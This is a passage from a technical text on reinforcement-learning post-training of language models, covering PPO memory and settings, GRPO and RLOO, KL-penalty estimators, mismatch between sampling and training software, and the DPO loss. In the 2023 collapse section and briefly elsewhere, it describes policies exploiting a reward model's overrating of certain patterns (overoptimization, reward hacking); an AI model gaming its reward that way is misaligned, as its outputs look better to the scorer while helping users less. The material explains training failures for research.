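The limit is relative, so it allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute increase in probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 loses its upward gradient at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Some later methods therefore raise the upper limit to keep the policy's answers varied.

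### Four networks in memory

PPO needs four networks, and training a network takes far more memory than running it. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight for a network in training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimizer's two running averages. A frozen network needs only 2. If all four networks have 7 billion weights, the totals are:

| Network | Role | Memory |
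|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers and learns from them | 112 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come, and also learns | 112 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | Scores finished answers | 14 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | 14 GB |

That makes 252 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation or the memory for sampling. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained policies of this size on machines with eight 80 GB processors each and still used memory-saving techniques.

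### The settings and their symptoms

Published advice on PPO settings covers wide ranges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives typical learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, a fiftyfold range, and KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.2. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a learning rate at the top of the textbook's range and automatically adjusts the KL coefficient to keep the KL near 6.

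Some of the symptoms below follow from how the update works, and others come from experiments described later in this section.

| Setting | What a run looks like when it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Too low: the score barely rises. Too high: it rises fast, then gradients grow, answers suddenly lengthen and performance collapses. |
| Batch size | Too small: early gains come quickly but stall. Too large: progress is slow at first and each step is expensive. |
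| KL coefficient | Too low: the score climbs while answers become longer and more alike. Too high: the policy hardly changes. |
| Clip range | Too narrow: learning is slow and rare tokens gain little probability. Too wide: one batch can change the policy abruptly. |
| Passes over each batch | Too few: rollouts go to waste. Too many: more and more tokens hit the clip limit, then performance collapses. |
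| Value model initialization | With an untrained value model, the advantages are misleading and early updates are erratic. |
| Reward and advantage normalization | Without it, updates grow and shrink with the scale of the scores. With too much, trivial differences in score cause full-sized updates. |

Three values for each of these seven settings make 2,187 combinations, too many for a team to try. The settings also interact. Zheng and colleagues found that some adjustments to the advantages and the value model's loss conflicted when combined.

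### Lessons from games and simulated robots

Researchers knew that RL was fragile before they applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, changing only the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). When they split the runs into two groups of five, each group's average learning curve looked as though it came from a different algorithm.

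*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) looked at small choices in PPO's code, such as rescaling the rewards. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, much of PPO's apparent advantage may come from these choices instead of the core algorithm. Papers often leave such details out, which is a problem for anyone working from a published description.

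These tricks don't always carry over to language models. Zheng and colleagues tried the same kind of reward scaling, and their runs went wrong in much the same way with or without it.

### What stopped collapse in 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested the components of PPO one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a learned reward model. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the answers to be better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Longer answers, a growing KL divergence from the reference model, and falling perplexity were better warning signs. Perplexity fell as the policy gave its own tokens higher and higher probabilities.

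Normalizing the rewards and cutting off extreme values delayed the collapse, but the same warning signs kept rising. Only two changes gave lasting stability. One was a KL penalty at every token, with a coefficient of 0.05, and the other was a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. The bonus was very hard to tune, and runs failed when the researchers changed its cutoff by just 10%, so they recommend the KL penalty. Changing PPO's clip range made little difference, and clipping did not stabilize training.

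Bai and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.001 at Anthropic and seen no significant effect from the penalty. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a coefficient 50 times smaller may have been too weak to matter, and the models and reward scales also differed. They also don't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like early stopping. A penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model prevents it from moving far along the overoptimization curve, however long the run lasts.

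Training the value model before the policy began to change made the early updates steadier. The value model worked about equally well whether it started as a copy of the reward model or of the supervised model. Skipping supervised fine-tuning of the policy badly damaged its language ability.

Zheng and colleagues combined the changes that worked into a recipe called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmful topics, people preferred its answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5%. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole recipe improved on supervised training, but not how much each part contributed. The researchers also stopped many of the individual tests early, once they could see a difference.

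### What GRPO and REINFORCE remove

The value model takes up 112 of the 252 GB in the example above, and its errors go straight into the advantages. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, does without one. It raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to how far the answer's reward is above or below some baseline. A modern version called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to each prompt. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the others. GRPO also compares answers within a group, but it keeps PPO's clipping and divides by the group's standard deviation:

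$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so neither $\lambda$ nor the value model's initialization matters any more. But the team now has to choose the group size $G$ and decide how to normalize and how to average over answers of different lengths.

**Group size.** *In-Context VLA* (2026) trained a model to control robots and found that accuracy improved quickly up to 16 rollouts per group and then leveled off, while compute kept growing in proportion to group size. Sixteen is a reasonable default, though the best size may differ for chat.

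**Normalization.** Dividing by the standard deviation can be risky with a learned reward. If four answers score 1.48, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.52, their GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four answers that score −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 have the same advantages, though the differences are 100 times larger. If the small differences are only noise in the reward model, GRPO weights that noise as heavily as it would real differences. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the best answer's advantage would be 0.03 in the first group and 2.67 in the second.

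The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, then over answers. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Later variants average differently to remove this bias.

### Whether the simpler methods are less fragile

The evidence on stability is mixed, and most of it comes from tasks with verifiable rewards. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE on models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO runs frequently collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE converged stably. But *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) ran GRPO and a version of PPO on mathematics with three seeds each, and neither looked unstable. GRPO's average scores ranged from 49.5 to 50.2 and PPO's from 50.4 to 51.2.

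Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe PPO, GRPO and DPO as sensitive to their settings when the reward is learned from preferences. They searched extensively over settings for each method and reported the best run. Their comparison therefore shows how well each method can perform after careful tuning, but not how often an ordinary attempt fails.

GRPO also shares some of PPO's weaknesses. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), extra passes over the same rollouts made GRPO's reward rise faster at first, but a growing share of tokens hit the clip limit. With eight or more passes, training collapsed for most models.

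The clip range matters more in these recent experiments than in those of Zheng and colleagues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the upper clip limit changed the best performance a GRPO-style method could reach, not just how fast it learned. They got better results with CISPO, a REINFORCE-style loss that caps the ratio and uses it as a weight. At a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, where PPO's gradient is zero, CISPO still trains on the token. CISPO gave almost the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

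Another approach limits how much probability moves. With PPO's clip range of 0.2, a token whose probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013 exceeds the limit, while one whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75 stays within it, even though that change is 50 times as large. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces PPO's ratio test with a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies. Results were similar for limits from 0.10 to 0.20, and every version tested outperformed GRPO, whose results varied more with its upper clip limit.

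Dropping the value model saves memory, but it doesn't reliably make training more stable. Replacing PPO's clipping rule has produced more convincing gains in robustness. Most of that evidence comes from tasks where outputs can be checked automatically, though *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* also tests its replacement for clipping in a standard RLHF pipeline with learned reward models.

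### Tuning at small scale

Teams usually tune on short runs because long ones cost too much. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on finding out whether short runs predict long ones. They trained mainly on mathematics problems with an automatic check, and fitted the share of held-out problems solved after $C$ GPU-hours with the curve

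$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting performance, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the point where half of the gain has arrived, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. Batch size shows why the ceiling and the speed need separate measurements:

| Answers per batch | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ | Share of gain after 5,000 GPU-hours | Share after 100,000 |
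|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 79% | over 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 21% | 98% |

The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves. A team that compared the two batch sizes at 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller one and end up with a worse model at 100,000 GPU-hours. The margin of error on the ceiling, estimated from three repeats of one recipe, is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.035 is probably real.

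Other settings mattered less than commonly believed. Three ways of normalizing advantages, including GRPO's, performed about equally well. That result may not hold for a learned reward. When every answer is either right or wrong and each group has 16 answers, the standard deviation of the rewards varies by at most a factor of about two among groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can't inflate tiny differences as it did in the example above.

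Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. When they undid one choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling but took longer. Their GRPO run, by contrast, became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. This is good evidence that RL on language models can be predictable, at least for an organization that can afford the search. The finding applies less well to RLHF, where true quality can peak and then fall instead of leveling off.

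Answer length was again a warning sign. With 768 answers per batch, training usually broke down when 10% to 15% of answers were cut off at the length limit. In ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Entropy was less informative because it fell almost identically with the smaller and larger batches, even though the larger batch gave much better results.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, used a surge in answer length to decide when to lower the learning rate. Their runs on mathematics with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ collapsed after about 300 steps. By around step 100, the average answer had grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. A constant rate of $10^{-7}$ avoided the early collapse but slowed learning. They kept the higher rate until about 1.8 times the step at which length surged, then halved it at regular intervals down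 to a tenth of its original value. This kept training stable and raised peak accuracy for models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They also found that a lower learning rate reduced the numerical mismatch between sampling and training software, which other researchers had blamed for such collapses.

A run can fail while its metrics look steady. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Only a separate test of accuracy can catch this.

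### How the KL penalty changes the gradient

Two teams can use the same algorithm and the same $\beta$ and still train with different penalties. Computing the exact KL would mean summing over every possible answer, so software estimates it from the sampled tokens. Two estimates are common:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

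Both estimators are correct on average, and $k_3$ is usually less noisy. The software can subtract the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's did, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Training depends on the gradient, and an estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient.

This is easy to check with a policy that has only two possible tokens. Suppose the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.19, and both estimates average 0.19. The gradient of the true KL with respect to the first token's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) is 0.22. A positive gradient means that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators*, in which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained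 two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics.

| Estimate and position | Average gradient in the example | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.22 (correct) | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the pushes from the two tokens cancel exactly on average, so the penalty adds noise without holding the policy back. Shah and colleagues found that training the Llama model was unstable at three of the four coefficients they tried. This mistake could be especially harmful in RLHF, because a team could believe its KL penalty was protecting against overoptimization when it had no such protection.

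With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient in the example points the wrong way. The estimate is large for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Subtracting it from the reward makes those tokens even less likely, which moves the policy further from the reference.

With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient has the right direction but the wrong size, because it is the gradient of a different divergence, in which the two models' roles are swapped. Training was stable, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage on mathematics was 6% for the Qwen model and 16% for Llama. On science questions outside the training domain, it was 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

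The symptoms can be easy to recognize. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains models that don't write strictly one token after another. In its runs with $k_1$ in the loss, the KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably. A true KL is never negative, so an average well below zero means something is wrong.

Teams that want the penalty in the loss can use a different estimate, $k_2 = \tfrac12\big(\log[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big)^2$. Its average value is wrong, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that its gradient is right as long as the current policy wrote the answers. In the example it is 0.22. In longer answers, changing an early token also changes which tokens are likely to follow, and Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that some implementations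 leave out that part of the gradient. They suggest that such mistakes may affect widely used open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct. A team that copies $\beta$ from a paper therefore needs to know which estimate the paper's code used and where the code applied it.

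## When sampling and training software disagree

RL systems usually run the policy in two programs. One samples answers, and the other computes gradients and updates the weights. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This training-inference mismatch can make a run collapse even when every reward is correct.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

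Sampling software generates many answers at once, each one token at a time, and programs such as vLLM do this very fast. Training software starts from finished answers, so it can process all their tokens in parallel, but it also has to compute gradients. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that popular open-source tools commonly pass data between a training loop and a separate sampling program.

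The two programs disagree because computers round numbers. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, rounding after each step. If it starts with the 1, the total rounds back to 1 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and the total rounds up to 1.0078. The order of addition depends on how the software divides the work across the processor, which can change with the number of answers being processed. The programs may also use different routines for the same operation, or round at different points.

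For a token $y_t$, the gap between the two programs is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{sample}}(y_t)$$

where both probabilities come from the same weights and the same preceding text. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the sampling program gives it 0.51, the gap is −0.02.

Most gaps are much smaller, but they add up. An answer's token gaps sum to the log of the ratio between its two probabilities. If the gaps average 0.001 in one direction over 1,000 tokens, the sum is 1 and the probabilities differ by a factor of $e^1 \approx 2.7$. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 22,000. If gaps of the same size had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the probabilities would typically differ by about 3% over 1,000 tokens.

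A few tokens have large gaps. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), Zhong, Ling and colleagues found gaps close to 1 in their training batches, so the two programs' probabilities for a single token differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. In one answer, the sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break.

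The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one processes the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two programs on about 20 million tokens from a model with 30 billion weights. About 10% of routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was 2.4 times as large as for an ordinary model with 8 billion weights.

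### How a small gap grows

Random rounding errors would make the gradient noisier. An error that favors the same tokens at every step does more harm, because it gives the gradient a consistent push that has nothing to do with which answers were good. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, separate this push from the useful signal:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[s] + \mathrm{Cov}(R, s)$$

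Here $R$ is the reward, $s$ is the gradient of the training program's log-probability for the sampled token, and the averages are over tokens drawn by the sampling program. The covariance is the useful signal because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, is zero when the two programs assign the same probabilities.

Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.51 and the training program gives it 0.50. The average gradient on the token's logit is then 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01, so training makes the token more likely. Once the training program's probability reaches 0.51, the sampling program may give the token 0.52 with the same new weights, so the gap remains and training keeps raising the token's probability.

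Marek and Ryabinin tested this on number puzzles by adding fixed random noise to the sampling program's weights. One corrected run did not collapse with the least noise, but collapsed at about step 180 with more noise and at about step 40 with the most. They suspect that a mild mismatch would eventually make a long run collapse too. This could explain why one team found 8-bit sampling stable with a simple correction, while Microsoft's researchers saw runs diverge with 16-bit sampling even though they tried to minimize the mismatch. But Marek and Ryabinin are extrapolating from short runs with a deliberately severe mismatch. In their own experiments, a 30-billion-weight model with 8-bit sampling trained stably for 800 steps without correction.

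Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average gradient $\mathbb{E}[s]$ directly. It was the best of the methods they tried under heavy rounding. It works less well when the sampling program's weights are also out of date, which happens in systems that keep sampling during training. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) examines how the method degrades as the weights get older.

### Removing the mismatch entirely

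Collapses have many possible causes, including bad settings and reward hacking, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary run how much the mismatch contributes. Zhong and colleagues built a sampling program, VeXact, whose token probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. It uses the same model code as the training program, and its low-level routines always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This makes sampling slower, and they present it mainly as a diagnostic tool.

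They first used REINFORCE with a single update per batch, so that the sampling weights were never out of date. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| Sampling program | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline that began after step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
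| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights was also much more stable with VeXact. Only the sampling program differed, so this is strong evidence that the vLLM runs would not have collapsed without the mismatch.

GRPO adds a complication because it takes several gradient steps on each batch and needs every token's old probability for the PPO ratio. Developers can get this probability by recomputation, in which the training program evaluates the finished answer again, or by bypass, in which the sampling program passes on the probability it used when it wrote the token.

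Suppose the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program gives it 0.30. With recomputation, the ratio starts at 0.30/0.30 = 1, so the disagreement doesn't trigger clipping. With bypass, the ratio starts at 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, already above the usual limit of 1.2. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient, even though the policy hasn't changed yet.

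Both methods failed in the GRPO experiments on the 1.7-billion-weight model, while VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern with two more seeds. VeXact was also more stable with a different set of problems and with a small Llama model.

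Recomputation distorted the updates in different ways for tokens with positive and negative advantages. According to the researchers, bypass failed because the gradient still comes from the training program, so an update can improve that program's probabilities without improving what the sampling program writes. They checked this over the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, where 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage with bypass and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

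*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) makes a similar point by separating progress in the training program from progress in the sampling program. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 62% under the training program, but the sampling program goes from 1 point worse to 4 points worse. The accuracy of the answers users get then falls from 59% to 58%. The paper proposes copying the updated weights to the sampling program and checking each update there.

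With recomputation, the average KL estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. They compared the current policy with the old one using probabilities from the training program alone, so they couldn't include its disagreement with the sampling program. With bypass, the estimates rose. A team that uses recomputation should therefore also record $\delta_t$. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the gap between the two programs grew before every collapse they observed.

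### Correcting the update

Some remedies leave the two programs as they are and change how much each token counts. Importance sampling multiplies a token's gradient by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability. In the example above, the token has a probability of 20% in the sampling program and 30% in the training program, so its gradient is multiplied by 1.5.

The exact ratio can be enormous for a rare token, which can then dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, often at 2. Developers can also reject tokens or whole answers when the mismatch is too large. Either way, the average gradient is no longer exactly right, and developers must choose another threshold.

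These corrections work in some experiments and fail in others. Qi and colleagues built a test from 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Runs with truncated importance sampling peaked at 82% and 88% in two codebases and then collapsed. Rejecting whole answers kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy peaked at 95%. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that only token-level truncation prevented a collapse, and that most of the other corrections led to a more complete collapse than no correction. Zhong and colleagues combined truncation with rejecting whole answers and came close to VeXact's results. They note that without a run like VeXact's for comparison, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

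Calibrated importance sampling, from Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, changes the cap from token to token. If $p$ is the training program's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the importance ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

The same disagreement therefore changes the ratio much more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. With $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, the ratio is 1.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 but 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1. A fixed cap of 2 allows large disagreements about likely tokens and mostly reduces the weights of unlikely ones. Yu and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ has nearly the same distribution for likely and unlikely tokens, so they cap $e^{\varepsilon}$ instead, which is the same as capping the ratio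 at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$. They use $\lambda = 2.3$, which gives a cap of 1.23 for the likely token and 3.07 for the unlikely one.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, with three seeds for each method. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | No correction | Truncation at 2 | FP16 | Best earlier method | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
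| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated importance sampling did best on every model, but it beat the strongest earlier method by less than one point each time. For very likely tokens, its cap gets so close to 1 that it starts to cut ordinary rounding error, so Yu and colleagues set a minimum on $1-p$. Without this minimum, the first model's average fell to 29.0%, which is worse than with no correction.

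With any correction of this kind, training still optimizes the weights for the training program, while users get answers from the sampling program. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap.

### Making the programs agree

FP16 is an older 16-bit format that uses more bits for precision and fewer for range than BF16. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.0078 in BF16, but FP16 can only store numbers up to about 66,000. Small gradients can also round to zero in FP16, so training software multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by the same factor. Common training software already includes this step.

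Qi and colleagues found that switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. On their test, GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% and 84% in the two codebases and then declined, while FP16 runs reached about 99%. Training in BF16 and sampling in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but sampling took nearly three times as long. However, Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed much as their BF16 runs had, and FP16 hardly helped in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Qi and colleagues also warn that FP16's limited range could cause problems in extremely large models.

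Routing replay deals with the mismatch specific to mixture-of-experts models. The sampling program records which experts processed each token, and the training program uses the same ones. Ma and colleagues found that this halved the KL divergence between the programs, to nearly the level of the ordinary model. They report better stability on mathematics and software engineering tasks. Replay doesn't help models without experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system, notes that transferring the recorded choices to the training program adds substantial overhead, though replaying them adds little.

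Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, investigated which rounding differences destabilize training. Software can run several operations separately and round to 16 bits after each one, or a compiler can combine them and keep the intermediate results in 32 bits until the end. By default, vLLM combines these operations and the training program doesn't. In their experiments, training was stable when both programs combined the operations or neither did. When only one did, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed.

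They then changed the training program to round numbers at the same points as vLLM in three parts of the model. In all four models they tried, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, training collapsed with the default setup but not with the aligned one. Aligning only the calculation that encodes each token's position was also enough to prevent collapse, though in one model it reduced the average KL between the programs by only 3.4%. So the average gap is a poor predictor of collapse, perhaps because some rounding errors affect the updates much more than others. All four models belong to the Qwen family, and a team with a different architecture would have to find which parts to align.

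| Remedy | What it changes | Cost | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | How much each token counts | An extra pass through the training program, about 25% of training cost | Qi and colleagues |
| Rejection of whole answers | Which answers count | The same extra pass, discarded answers and slower learning | Qi and colleagues |
| Calibrated importance sampling | The cap on each token's weight | Almost nothing once both probabilities are available | Yu and colleagues |
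| FP16 | The number format in both programs | No loss of speed, but a narrower range | Qi and colleagues |
| Routing replay | Which experts the training program uses | 3.45% slower, plus memory for the recorded choices | Ma and colleagues |
| Aligned rounding | Where the training program rounds | 1% to 2% more time per training pass for one part, 5% to 11% for three | Ke and colleagues |

### Numerical error or unstable optimization

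Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows because of what happens during optimization, and that it is not fundamentally a problem of precision. Their gradients became larger during training, although the useful signal should shrink as a model fits its data, so they infer that noise made up more and more of the gradient. The mismatch grew at the same time. Their schedule, which lowers the learning rate some time after answers suddenly become longer, kept both under control. It also rescued the FP16 run and a run in which rejecting tokens with a large mismatch had failed.

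They suggest that noisy updates move the weights to regions where small rounding errors have larger effects. Longer answers also make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may be much smaller.

VeXact shows that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse when everything else stays the same. It doesn't show that the initial rounding error was enough to cause one, and the 30-billion-weight run with vLLM improved for 280 steps before it declined. Zhang and colleagues show that smaller updates can prevent a collapse while the mismatch remains. The mismatch could still be harmful, because a lower learning rate would also slow down any harm it causes. Their FP16 run is also inconclusive, since FP16 reduces the mismatch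 without eliminating it.

A feedback loop would explain both results. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, you can stop the howl by moving the microphone or turning down the volume. Similarly, a developer could stop a training collapse by making the sampling and training programs agree or by taking smaller training steps.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, provide more direct evidence for such a loop. They applied truncated importance sampling to a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. The mismatch grew much more slowly, even though this technique changes how much each token counts and not either program's arithmetic. Biased updates were therefore apparently making the mismatch worse. It still grew somewhat, which suggests other causes. Tighter clipping of individual tokens was associated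 with faster growth, although clipping is supposed to stabilize training.

Ke and colleagues' results suggest that a lower learning rate isn't always necessary. They used two of the same starting models as Zhang and colleagues and the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Aligned rounding prevented collapse without a learning-rate schedule. But Ke and colleagues trained on different problems and sampled half as many answers to each. A more decisive test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' runs with identical numerics in sampling and training, and check whether the gradients still became noisier.

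Developers can use the schedule without changing the numerical software. But it slows learning later in the run, and its timing is based on experiments with only two models.

### What carries over to RLHF

All these collapses happened on tasks with verifiable rewards, mostly mathematics. They show that RL can fail even when the reward is accurate, so a failed RLHF run isn't necessarily caused by flawed labels or a flawed reward model.

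The mismatch should also occur when a reward model scores the answers, because it arises before scoring. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a system with separate sampling and training that can take its rewards from a reward model or from rules. Drift could be worse with a reward model, because drift grows with the average reward and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If most answers score around 5, drift is five times as strong as when they score around 1, even if the differences between answers are the same. Subtracting a group average, as GRPO does, removes most but not all of this effect.

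The mismatch can also distort the KL penalty. If the software takes the policy's probabilities from the sampling program and the reference model's from the training program, part of the measured divergence is rounding error. An average gap of 0.001 per token shifts the KL estimate for a 1,000-token answer by 1, which changes the answer's reward by 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Other features of RLHF may make the problem milder. Chat answers are often shorter than mathematical reasoning, and the same average gap over 300 tokens changes an answer's probability by a factor of only 1.35. RLHF runs also usually include a KL penalty, which may counteract some of the drift. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues used one. None of the experiments in this section used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it is unclear how often the mismatch ruins RLHF runs, or whether the remedies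 would work as well in them.

The training reward gives some indication of the cause. In the VeXact study, it fell when the mismatch ruined a run, whereas in overoptimization it would keep rising. A falling reward is therefore a reason to compare the two programs' probabilities before collecting new labels, though too high a learning rate can also make the reward fall.

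## Direct preference optimization as a way to avoid RL

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with the same kind of updates as supervised fine-tuning, so it needs neither RL nor a separate reward model. This avoids most of the problems in the last two sections, but DPO can fail in other ways. In several controlled comparisons, it did worse than RL unless the policy kept generating new answers to be compared during training.

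### From the RL objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same KL-penalized objective as PPO. Its best policy is the one from the section on overoptimization, now with the normalizing term written out:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

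$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

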